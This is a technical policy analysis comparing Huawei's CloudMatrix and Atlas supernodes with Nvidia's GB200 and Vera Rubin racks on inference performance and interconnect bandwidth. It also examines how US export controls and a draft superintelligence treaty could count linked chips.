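Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of a supernode's 384 chips. One group of 160 chips wrote answers, and six groups of 16 read prompts. Each of the answer-writing group's 320 dies held one expert. Together they held the 256 different experts, 32 spare copies to even out the load, and 32 copies of a shared expert that every token uses.

For prompts of 4,096 tokens, each chip read 5,655 tokens a second. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load on the experts. For writing, each chip served 96 users at 49.4 milliseconds per token, or 1,943 tokens a second in total. The model drafts one extra token in each step and checks it in the next, and for this figure Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 percent of the drafts would be right.

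Faster answers cost a lot of throughput:

| Limit on time per token | Users per chip | Time achieved | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |

Huawei's commercial service has since done better. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports a peak of 2,400 tokens a second per chip at about 50 milliseconds, although the service usually aims for 35 milliseconds. In one arrangement, the service spreads DeepSeek's models over all 768 dies, with 288 for the experts and 480 for the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones.

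### The comparison with Nvidia's H100 and H800

Zuo and colleagues compare their system with published results for two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. They divide each result by the chip's nominal computing speed, which is about 1,500 teraflops for the Ascend in INT8 and 1,980 for the Nvidia chips in FP8. SGLang, which appears in the table, is an open-source program for serving models.

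| System | Reading, tokens/s per chip | Reading, per teraflop | Writing, tokens/s per chip | Writing, per teraflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| H800, DeepSeek in daily use | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |

Huawei's claim to lead in efficiency depends partly on a projected speed of 6,688 tokens a second. At that speed, the Ascend reads 4.45 tokens per teraflop and beats every Nvidia result. At the 5,655 tokens a second it actually reached, it falls slightly behind DeepSeek's test on the H800. That test may itself have had a nearly ideal load, so it is unclear which chip would lead in a fair comparison.

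Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip writes tokens, so it is a better basis for comparison than nominal computing speed. The Ascend 910C reads 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, and the H100 and H800 read 3.35. Per terabyte of memory bandwidth, Huawei's system writes 6 percent fewer tokens than SGLang on the H100 and 13 percent fewer than DeepSeek's test on the H800. The comparison is still rough, because both Nvidia tests served 128 users per chip to Huawei's 96, and each user waited slightly longer for a token.

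The study is good evidence that Huawei's software used its chips about as well as the best software used the H100 in early 2025. It provides little evidence about the GB200 NVL72, the rack that Huawei's machine competed with.

Zuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek's trick of alternating between two batches raised writing speed by 6 to 9 percent on the CloudMatrix, compared with the 35 percent that SGLang's developers reported on H100 clusters. This suggests that Huawei's chips spent much less time waiting on the network. But the trick also recovered much of the speed that the H100 clusters lost to slow links.

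### How much of the link speed software reaches

Each Ascend die is rated to send 196 gigabytes a second. The table shows the one-way speeds that two teams measured. "Before" is the speed with Huawei's standard software, and "after" is the speed with StrataCL, a communication library that Hu and colleagues wrote.

| Task | Dies | GB/s per die, before | GB/s per die, after | Share of 196 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
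| Plain copy between nodes | 2 | 150 to 164 | not applicable | 77 to 84% |
| Sending tokens to experts, large batches | 32 | 98 | 130 | 50%, then 66% |
| Collecting the replies, large batches | 32 | 85 | 121 | 43%, then 62% |
| Sending tokens to experts, low delay | 32 | 61 | 107 | 31%, then 55% |
| Collecting the replies, low delay | 32 | 68 | 108 | 35%, then 55% |
| Sending tokens to experts (Zuo and colleagues) | 256 | 54 | not tested | 28% |
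| Collecting the replies (Zuo and colleagues) | 256 | 103 | not tested | 53% |

The wires account for only part of the shortfall, because the measured time for sending tokens to experts also includes compressing the data, waiting for the slowest die and sorting what arrives. The losses also grow with the number of dies. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the sending speed fell from 71 gigabytes a second with 8 dies to 54 with 256, which they call a bottleneck in their current software.

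An H800 reached 39 gigabytes a second in the same test, or 78 percent of its 50-gigabyte InfiniBand link. An Ascend chip, which has two dies, therefore moved 2.8 times as much data to the experts and about 5 times as much back, although its links are rated nearly 8 times as fast. Comparing rated speeds would have overstated Huawei's practical advantage by half or more.

Hu and colleagues made three main changes:

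- Standard software copies data into a separate buffer before sending. StrataCL prepares memory for remote access as soon as a program reserves it, so chips can read each other's data in place.
- It divides the copying more evenly among a die's cores. In one test, the gap between the first and the last core to finish fell from 43 percent to under 5.
- It hands long copies to the chip's separate copying engine.

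On a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, running on 192 dies, the first software change raised throughput to 1.4 times that of Huawei's standard library. The second brought it to 1.7 times and the third to 1.9, all with the same link speed. Some of the team work for Huawei, but the baseline was Huawei's own product, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

### DeepSeek models on Nvidia's racks

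The best test of a larger domain's value comes from Nvidia's side, because it compares similar chips on different networks. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a continuously updated open-source benchmark (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). The firm's *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) compares the 72-chip rack with servers that link eight Blackwell chips by NVLink and use Ethernet beyond that. At 125 tokens a second for each user, the rack delivered up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip. SemiAnalysis puts a chip-hour at $2.21 in the rack and $1.95 in the server, so at that ratio each token would cost about 74 percent less in the rack.

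The summary in SemiAnalysis' *Articles* attributes the gap to the number of chips over which the software could spread the experts, up to 32 in the rack but only eight in the server. Each chip has an eighteenth as much bandwidth over Ethernet as over NVLink, and the transfers then take longer than the computing.

The memory arithmetic fits this explanation. At four bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, and a Blackwell chip reads about 8 terabytes a second. A user receiving 125 tokens a second waits 8 milliseconds for each one. Eight chips need 5.2 of those milliseconds to read the model, while 32 chips need 1.3. Drafting extra tokens relaxes the limit for both setups, since one step can then yield several tokens.

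Huawei's 160 chips, at eight bits per parameter, also need 1.3 milliseconds. Its larger domain made up for slower memory and more bits per parameter, and did about the same work as less than half of Nvidia's rack. For DeepSeek-R1, 72 strong chips seem to be enough.

In *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, SemiAnalysis goes too far in arguing that spreading a model's experts over many chips requires a rack-scale NVLink domain. DeepSeek spread them over 144 H800 chips on InfiniBand. But the H800 is much slower than the NVL72's chips, and DeepSeek served each user about 20 tokens a second, so the transfers had more time to finish. A fast network helps more when the chips are faster and users need quicker responses.

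In the same article, the GB300 rack delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, even though both racks have the same NVLink speed. SemiAnalysis credits the GB300's 50 percent larger memory, which left room to split the model more widely.

Companies submit their own runs to MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules and published results. For its offline test, which sets no limit on response time, Nvidia lists September 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1 of 1,253 tokens a second per chip on an eight-chip H200 server, 4,024 on the GB200 rack and 5,842 on the GB300 rack. MLPerf's organisers did not verify the H200 result. The racks have newer chips as well as a larger domain, so their lead is weaker evidence about networks than the InferenceX test.

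By April 2026, the cloud company Nebius had reached 673,936 tokens a second on one GB300 rack, or about 9,400 per chip (Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*). Nvidia joined four such racks with InfiniBand and reached 2.49 million, or about 8,600 per chip (The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*). The four racks had nearly the same throughput per chip as one, even though they shared no scale-up network. In an offline test, each rack can run its own copy of the model. Nvidia credits software with raising the GB300 rack's throughput by up to 2.7 times in one round of the benchmark (NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*).

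Nebius's per-chip figure is nearly five times Huawei's 1,943, but the two tests differ in response time, number format and date. The GB300 is also a newer and much faster chip, so the ratio does not show which network performs better.

Nvidia claims Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on long coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result when Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reported it. Links that are 1.67 times as fast can explain only a small part of such a gain.

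### Training and the 20 percent claim

Hu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 512 dies. With Huawei's standard library, data transfers slowed the computing that ran alongside them by 25 percent, because both competed for the same memory and cores. StrataCL cut the time per training step by a factor of up to 1.4. The gain shrank as training went on because the model learned to spread its tokens more evenly over the experts, which left less imbalance to correct.

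Nvidia reports that its largest entry in the June 2026 round of MLPerf trained DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's target in 2.02 minutes. A comparison would need utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic, and neither result gives it. Time per step and time to a target both depend on how many chips take part.

In a September 2026 press release, *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters*, published by Baldock (2026), Huawei said that models use as little as 20 percent of the computing capacity of a 100,000-chip cluster, and that much of the rest sits idle while data move. That figure is a worst case for the "traditional" designs that Huawei wants customers to replace, and the release offers no data to support it.

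Communication alone probably does not explain a figure as low as 20 percent of peak speed. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which communication takes 30 to 45 percent of training time. Even at 45 percent, the chips would have to run at only 36 percent of peak the rest of the time to average 20 percent. Zuo and colleagues measured 77 to 83 percent of peak for large matrix multiplications on an Ascend die and 65 percent for the attention calculation. Other losses, such as failures and waiting for the slowest chip, would have to make up the difference.

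The claim agrees with Huawei's simulation, in which larger supernodes raised the useful share of a 100,000-chip cluster's speed by a factor of 2.75. Together the two figures imply 55 percent utilisation. But both come from Huawei, which sells the supernodes, so their agreement adds little support.

### Which work gains from a larger domain

Chips can also read prompts faster when users continue earlier conversations, because the chips can fetch stored results instead of computing them again. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, reusing 90 percent of each prompt made reading 2.28 times as fast as with no reuse. Reading was up to 1.52 times as fast when the chips fetched the stored data over the scale-up network instead of the ordinary data-centre network. The benefit depends on how many users return, and new prompts gain nothing.

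A larger domain can also be easier to fill. Zuo and colleagues simulated a mix of jobs, based on records from real use, in which each job needed a block of about 10 chips on average within one supernode. A 384-chip supernode kept more than 94 percent of its chips assigned, and a 224-chip one kept less than 91 percent. This small gain comes from having more room to fit jobs together, so it does not require all 384 chips to exchange data at full speed.

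Work that tolerates slow answers gains least from large domains, as the four linked GB300 racks showed. An operator processing a large backlog of documents could use many small domains and lose little performance, but a service that promises quick answers from a very large mixture-of-experts model would lose much more.

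## Interconnect limits in past rules and proposed agreements

In October 2022 the US government began using link speed as one test of which AI chips need a licence for export to China, but it dropped that test a year later. Newer US rules limit computing speed and memory bandwidth instead. One draft of an international agreement uses link speed only to decide which chips belong to the same cluster.

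### The October 2022 threshold

The test appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, known as BIS, runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, adding up both directions and all its connections except those to memory chips.
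- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800. A chip could reach this with 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

BIS based the test on the highest speeds a maker claimed in a manual or brochure. The test also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes a second, so makers could not comply by slowing a chip with a removable software setting.

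A second, weaker tier covered any chip with at least 8 trillion operations a second or 150 gigabytes a second of transfer, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. Fast links alone were enough to put a chip in this tier, but it required licences only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

BIS said it wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. The thresholds were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which had exactly 600 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth and scored 4,992 on the computing test.

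### How Nvidia responded

Because a chip had to meet both conditions to need a licence, Nvidia avoided the requirement by cutting link bandwidth while keeping computing performance the same. The A800 was an A100 with a third less NVLink bandwidth, and the H800 was an H100 with less than half the NVLink bandwidth.

| Nvidia chip | Computing score | NVLink, both directions | Covered by the 2022 test | Covered by the 2023 test |
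|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | no | no |

The H800's computing score was more than three times BIS's limit. Its scale-out network was also as fast as the H100's, because Nvidia could choose which links to slow and slowed only NVLink. Chinese buyers therefore lost speed mainly inside each eight-chip server. DeepSeek's scheduling methods recovered some of that loss.

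### Why BIS dropped the link test

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced the test and removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. BIS cited public comments, recent technical developments, and its analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. Export Compliance Daily quotes a more specific reason, that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link criterion too easy to game.

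The new test uses total processing performance (TPP), which is essentially the old computing score, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq, the main tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. CSIS describes this as lowering the limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applies only to chips that also meet the density threshold.

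BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones with the same combined power, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the worry as "chiplet workarounds" that string chips together. Density addresses this indirectly, by covering small chips made with advanced processes. It does not limit how many chips a buyer connects or how fast the links between them are.

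Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the 2023 controls begins. It kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, and its memory was faster than the H100's. The 2022 test would not have covered the H20 either, because the chip's computing score was too low. Under the 2023 rule, slowing the links no longer helped a chip avoid the controls, so Nvidia cut computing performance and had no reason to cut anything else.

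Link speed briefly returned to US export controls in a different form. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government agreed to allow H20 sales again that summer.

### What the 2026 rules count

The January 2026 rule does use memory bandwidth. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews exports to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. If a chip reaches either limit, BIS presumes that it will deny the license. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

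The rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, but exporters must report it, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the figure by testing samples before shipment. BIS defines this bandwidth as the total transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, adding both directions and excluding links to other chips in the same package. The total includes NVLink, scale-out links and the connection to the CPU.

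If a chip in a supernode reads distant memory over its links, BIS can count that traffic under its definitions as interconnect bandwidth instead of memory bandwidth. A maker could get around the memory limit by moving some memory to the far end of a link. This loophole is small for now, because links are much slower than local memory. Even a Rubin chip has only 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 19.2 of memory bandwidth.

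The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, and says experts generally give the H200 an advantage over Huawei's Ascend chips in cluster-scale networking. The H200 does have faster links per chip, at 900 gigabytes a second compared with 700 to 784 for the Ascend 910C. But an advantage in the size of the scale-up domain is doubtful, since Nvidia usually sells the H200 in eight-chip servers.

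A second rule, in force since November 19, 2026, counts the computing power of whole data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required when a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s, or a little more than one Vera Rubin rack.

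The limit also applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition depends on what the network does, so operators cannot avoid it by choosing slightly slower links. But what counts as a unified whole is open to dispute, and the firm suggests that companies comment on how BIS will add sites together.

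### Why export limits do not reach Huawei's domains

An Ascend 910C would have exceeded both limits of the 2022 test, with at least 700 gigabytes a second of link bandwidth and a computing score of about 12,000. This made no difference to Huawei, because the test applied to chips exported to China. Huawei makes its supernodes in China for Chinese customers, with its own links and switches, so there is no export to license.

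A bandwidth limit on each chip would also only weakly limit a domain's total bandwidth. The 2022 test did not cap the number of chips. A domain of 8,192 chips with 599 gigabytes a second each, just under the threshold, would have a total bandwidth of 4.9 petabytes a second, 23 times that of a Vera Rubin rack.

US rules can still affect Huawei through the parts it needs. The 2022 rule required a licence to send certain chip designs out of China if a Chinese company had made them with American software, which makes it harder for such companies to use foreign factories. BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI accelerators. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for factories to show that chips from unapproved designers fall outside the controls. These measures can reduce the number of Ascend chips, but they don't restrict how Huawei connects the ones it has. They also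 don't stop every shipment, as Huawei's supply of TSMC dies showed.

### The draft treaty's covered cluster

An agreement between states could apply to both Huawei and Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is an American organisation that studies the dangers of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though the team says the political will for it does not yet exist.

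The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these limits, countries would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, open to inspection. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which is 15,824 teraflops in 16-bit numbers or 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

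1. They are physically in the same place.
2. The total bandwidth between separate servers is more than 25 gigabits a second.
3. They are networked to perform workloads together.

The bandwidth figure determines which chips count as part of a cluster, and countries could run networks of any speed inside a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not form a cluster by accident. They picked 16 H100s for a similar reason. A set that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own one.

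The size also follows from the training limits. At half of their peak speed in FP8, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A secret project with a smaller set could do some training that needs approval but would struggle to do training that the draft bans. The team estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times the proposed threshold for a ban. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, so the American limit on link speed had not prevented a run of that size.

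The draft lists both the GB200 NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384 as examples of covered clusters, and its limits are so low that a small part of either would be covered. Eleven Ascend 910C chips would exceed the memory limit, while it would take 22 to exceed the computing limit.

The unit needs more work because the draft defines an H100-equivalent both as 989 teraflops in 16-bit numbers and as a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for newer chips that are much faster in shorter number formats. A Rubin chip counts as about four H100s by the first definition and almost nine by the second, so a covered cluster would take four Rubin chips under the first and two under the second. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and would let a technical body revise them.

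### What the 25-gigabit test adds

The bandwidth test matters mainly for chips at different sites, where someone might try to spread a large training run over many small, undeclared sets. Chips in the same building already form a cluster regardless of bandwidth, and a single 400-gigabit optical module carries 16 times the threshold.

A link of 25 gigabits a second takes 0.32 seconds to carry a gigabyte, while an Ascend chip's scale-up links take 2.6 milliseconds. Tensor and expert parallelism would be impractical over the slower link. Data parallelism can tolerate slow links if the sites combine their results less often, which is probably why the draft also covers chips that work together over any network. This condition would be harder for inspectors to check because it depends on how people use the chips.

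The draft does not specify whether the 25 gigabits count one direction or both, which could change the result by a factor of two. It also does not make clear whether a supernode that behaves as one computer contains one "host" or many. Because of the first condition, this does not matter for a machine in a single building.

Countries would also have to list the interconnects of their covered clusters in a register and update it every 90 days. As in the January 2026 export rule, link speed would have to be reported but would have no maximum.

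The main weakness of the draft's limit of 16 is that it would be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. They accept this difficulty because a higher limit would let undeclared sites do more training.

### Fixed sets

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, propose building the limit into the chips. They describe a "fixed set", a small group of chips that can exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The aim is to let exporters sell chips that would otherwise need a licence, while making it hard for buyers to combine them into a large cluster.

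A rule based on this idea would need two thresholds, one for the number of chips in a set and one for the speed of the links leaving it. In the earlier example of 160 chips that each send a gigabyte, about 96 percent of the data must leave the sets if each set has eight chips. Sending that data takes 19 milliseconds at an ordinary scale-out speed of 50 gigabytes a second per chip, and would take almost a second if the rule allowed only 1 gigabyte a second per chip.

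Work that fits inside one set would run as fast as before, so a buyer could still serve many models. The limit would mostly affect models too large for one set and training runs across many sets. Training that rarely combines its results could still be possible, as it could under the treaty's 25-gigabit test.

The outer limit would have to cover every route out of a chip, including the one through the CPU and the ordinary data-centre network. Otherwise a buyer could send data around the slow links. The size of the set would also need regular updates. Eight Rubin chips match about 32 H100s in 16-bit computing speed, so a set of eight, which was small in 2024, would already exceed the draft treaty's limit if it used Rubin chips.

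Current chips are not ready for this kind of control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a state, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. This is one reason their draft relies on inspecting buildings. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tightening controls only on chips with weaker security, and lists fixed sets as one possible way to enforce export rules.

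The United States could use export rules to require such a mechanism in the chips Nvidia sells abroad. Huawei would have no similar reason to add one to the chips it sells in China, so a fixed-set limit would apply to its supernodes only if the Chinese government agreed to require it.

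## Which interconnect quantity a treaty should count

A cap on the number of linked chips would restrict Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 but not Nvidia's racks, and a cap on each chip's link speed would do the reverse. The other candidates have problems too, so a treaty would probably do better to limit computing power and use link speed only to decide which chips count as one machine.

### Five machines in one table

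The Atlas 950 here is the 1,024-chip version, the largest on Huawei's product page. All bandwidths count both directions.

| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 | Atlas 960E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | shipped | shipped | shipped | shipped | announced |
| Chips (packages) | 72 | 72 | 384 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Compute dies | 144 | 144 | 768 | 2,048 | not published |
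| Bandwidth per chip, TB/s | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 1.68 | about 2 (estimate) |
| Aggregate bandwidth, TB/s | 130 | 216 | 269 | 1,720 | about 8,000 (estimate) |
| Bisection bandwidth, TB/s | 65 | 108 | 134 | 57 to 115 (estimate) | unknown |
| BF16 speed, petaflops | 180 | 288 | 300 | 498 | not published |
| Eight-bit speed, petaflops | 360 | 1,260 | 580 | 941 | 8,000 |
| TB/s per BF16 petaflop | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3.5 | unknown |
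| TB/s per eight-bit petaflop | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.8 | about 1 (estimate) |

In Nvidia's racks, the aggregate interconnect bandwidth is 72 times that of one chip. Converge Digest describes the network as non-blocking between all 72 chips, so the bisection bandwidth is half the aggregate.

The CloudMatrix 384's bandwidth figures count only the data its links carry, as Nvidia's do. At the raw link rate, which Zuo and colleagues seem to use, each chip has 784 gigabytes a second of bandwidth and the whole supernode has 301 terabytes a second. The machine's eight-bit computing speed is for INT8.

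Huawei gives the Atlas 950's figures per cabinet of 64 chips, so the totals are 16 times as large. A speed of 1.68 terabytes a second exactly matches 60 lanes running at a raw rate of 112 gigabits a second in each direction. If Huawei used the raw rate, the chip can send and receive a combined total of about 1.5 terabytes of data a second. The count of two compute dies in each Ascend 950 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

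Huawei publishes no bisection bandwidth for the Atlas 950, so the figure here is an estimate. If the machine follows the UB-Mesh design, its 16 racks form a four-by-four grid, and each rack has a direct 128-lane link to every other rack in its row and column. A cut down the middle of the grid leaves two racks of each row on either side, so it crosses four links per row, or 16 in total. Those links have 2,048 lanes and carry 57 terabytes a second. The design also gives each chip four lanes to large switches. If those switches connect racks within the group, the figure doubles to 115 terabytes a second. The Atlas 950 would have eight times the aggregate bandwidth of a Vera Rubin rack, but only about the same bisection bandwidth if the switches connect its racks, and about half as much if they don't.

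The Atlas 960E has the most gaps in its published specifications. Huawei gives its chip count, FP8 and FP4 speeds and number of optical engines, but no link bandwidth. The estimate of 2 terabytes a second per chip comes from Xu's 2025 roadmap, and the engine count is consistent with it. 林 notes in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程* that several of Huawei's performance claims come from its own tests or simulations.

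### The closest pair

The Vera Rubin NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384 differ by only 4 percent in BF16 speed. They differ widely on other measures, and each system is higher on some of them.

| Quantity | CloudMatrix 384 divided by Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Chips, or dies | 5.3 |
| Memory capacity | 2.4 |
| Aggregate or bisection bandwidth | 1.2 (1.4 at Huawei's raw link rate) |
| BF16 speed | 1.04 |
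| Memory bandwidth | 0.88 |
| Eight-bit speed | 0.46 |
| Bandwidth per chip | 0.23 (0.26 at the raw rate) |

Huawei's machine is more than five times as large as Nvidia's by one measure and less than a quarter as large by another, so each government could choose a plausible measure that makes the other's machine look larger.

The two systems tie in BF16, but Nvidia's rack is also 2.2 times as fast with eight-bit numbers. The American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is based on each chip's highest-scoring format. By that measure, the Vera Rubin rack scores 10.1 million and the CloudMatrix 384 scores 4.8 million. If a treaty limited "petaflops" without naming a number format, its parties could dispute a factor of two in performance.

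### Sample caps

The caps below are round numbers chosen to fall among the five machines. "Yes" means that the machine is over the cap.

| Quantity and sample cap | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 | Atlas 960E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips per domain | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5 TB/s per chip | yes | yes | no | yes | probably |
| 250 TB/s aggregate | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
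| 100 TB/s bisection | no | yes | yes | unclear | probably |
| 1 TB/s per BF16 petaflop | no | no | no | yes | probably |
| 250 petaflops in BF16 | no | yes | yes | yes | almost certainly |
| 1,000 petaflops in eight-bit formats | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 100 switch chips | no (18) | no (36) | yes (448) | not published | not published |
| 1,000 optical modules or engines | no | no | yes (5,376) | not published | yes (5,500) |

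Only the caps on BF16 speed, bisection bandwidth and bandwidth per BF16 petaflop treat the closest pair alike, and neither machine exceeds the last of these caps. Several of the results depend on which figures are used. At the raw link rate and Zuo and colleagues' speed of 289 petaflops, the CloudMatrix has 1.04 terabytes a second per petaflop, which exceeds the cap of 1. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 advertises "up to 1 EFLOPS" (1,000 petaflops), but its cabinet figures add up to 941.

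### Counting chips

An inspector can count chips without trusting a data sheet, and the count doesn't depend on number formats or on how a maker rates its links. It is also somewhat related to what the machine can do, since a larger domain can spread a model's experts across more chips.

But the cap of 100 permits Nvidia's rack and forbids Huawei's supernode, even though Nvidia's rack is as fast in BF16 and faster in eight-bit formats. The cap would also restrict Google, an American company. Epoch AI notes that Google links 9,216 of its own TPU accelerators in one pod, more than Huawei has shown in any supernode.

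The easiest way around a chip count is to build bigger chips. Nvidia planned a Rubin Ultra package with four dies instead of two, which would have doubled the silicon in a domain without changing the count. Negotiators could count dies, but they would need to decide which dies matter, because Rubin already puts its input and output circuits on separate dies. Dies also vary in size. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres each and the Ascend 910C's are about 665.

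A maker could also shrink its domains on paper by calling some of the links scale-out. Huawei sells the Atlas 950 in sizes of 64 and 1,024 chips. A buyer could declare sixteen machines of 64 chips, each under the cap, and connect them later. Huawei also says that customers can join Atlas 960E supernodes over either UnifiedBus or Ethernet, in clusters of up to 512,000 chips. If UnifiedBus connects the whole cluster, the domain's boundary is unclear. A chip count therefore needs a separate rule for which chips belong to the same domain.

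### Link speed per chip

This quantity is the easiest to test because a laboratory needs only one sample chip. American export rules already require such a test. A low enough limit would slow any work that one chip can't do alone.

A maker can get around a cap on bandwidth per chip by using more chips. With a cap of 1.5 terabytes a second, the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 fall well below the limit and those in Nvidia's GB200 rack exceed it, yet the CloudMatrix has twice the rack's aggregate bandwidth. Nvidia could also sell Rubin's two dies in separate packages. Each package would have 1.5 terabytes a second, exactly at the cap, and the rack's total bandwidth would not change.

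The treaty would also have to define which links count. Each Rubin chip has 3.0 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, but NVIDIA also lists 1.8 terabytes a second between each Vera CPU and its two Rubin chips, and 0.45 for each chip's scale-out network. Counting all three, with the CPU bandwidth split evenly between the two chips, gives about 4.35 terabytes a second per chip, 45 percent more than NVLink alone.

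Negotiators could respond to the splitting trick by capping bandwidth divided by computing speed, so that a half-sized chip gets half the allowance. This ratio is useful for describing a design, but capping it creates a worse problem, because a maker can then pass by adding computing speed. Rubin has nearly the same bandwidth per BF16 petaflop as Blackwell, but less than half as much per eight-bit petaflop, because Nvidia sped up the short formats so much. A cap would therefore reward Nvidia for making its rack more powerful. It would also single out the Atlas 950, which has the lowest BF16 speed per chip of any machine in the table for which a figure exists.

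### Aggregate and bisection bandwidth

Aggregate bandwidth has the advantage of rising whether a maker adds chips or speeds up the links. The two machines in the closest pair differ by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 on this measure, and makers usually publish it.

The main weakness of counting total bandwidth per domain is that the result depends on where one domain ends and the next begins. Eight Vera Rubin racks have 8 × 216 = 1,728 terabytes a second in total, almost exactly the same as one 1,024-chip Atlas 950, and 4.6 times its BF16 speed. The Atlas is far over the cap of 250 terabytes a second, but the eight racks pass because each is a separate domain. An operator could also get a CloudMatrix 384 under the cap by splitting it into two separate halves, each with 134 terabytes a second.

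Aggregate bandwidth also overstates the capacity of networks like UB-Mesh, where data for distant chips must cross several links. Bisection bandwidth corrects for this and is a better measure for jobs that use the whole domain.

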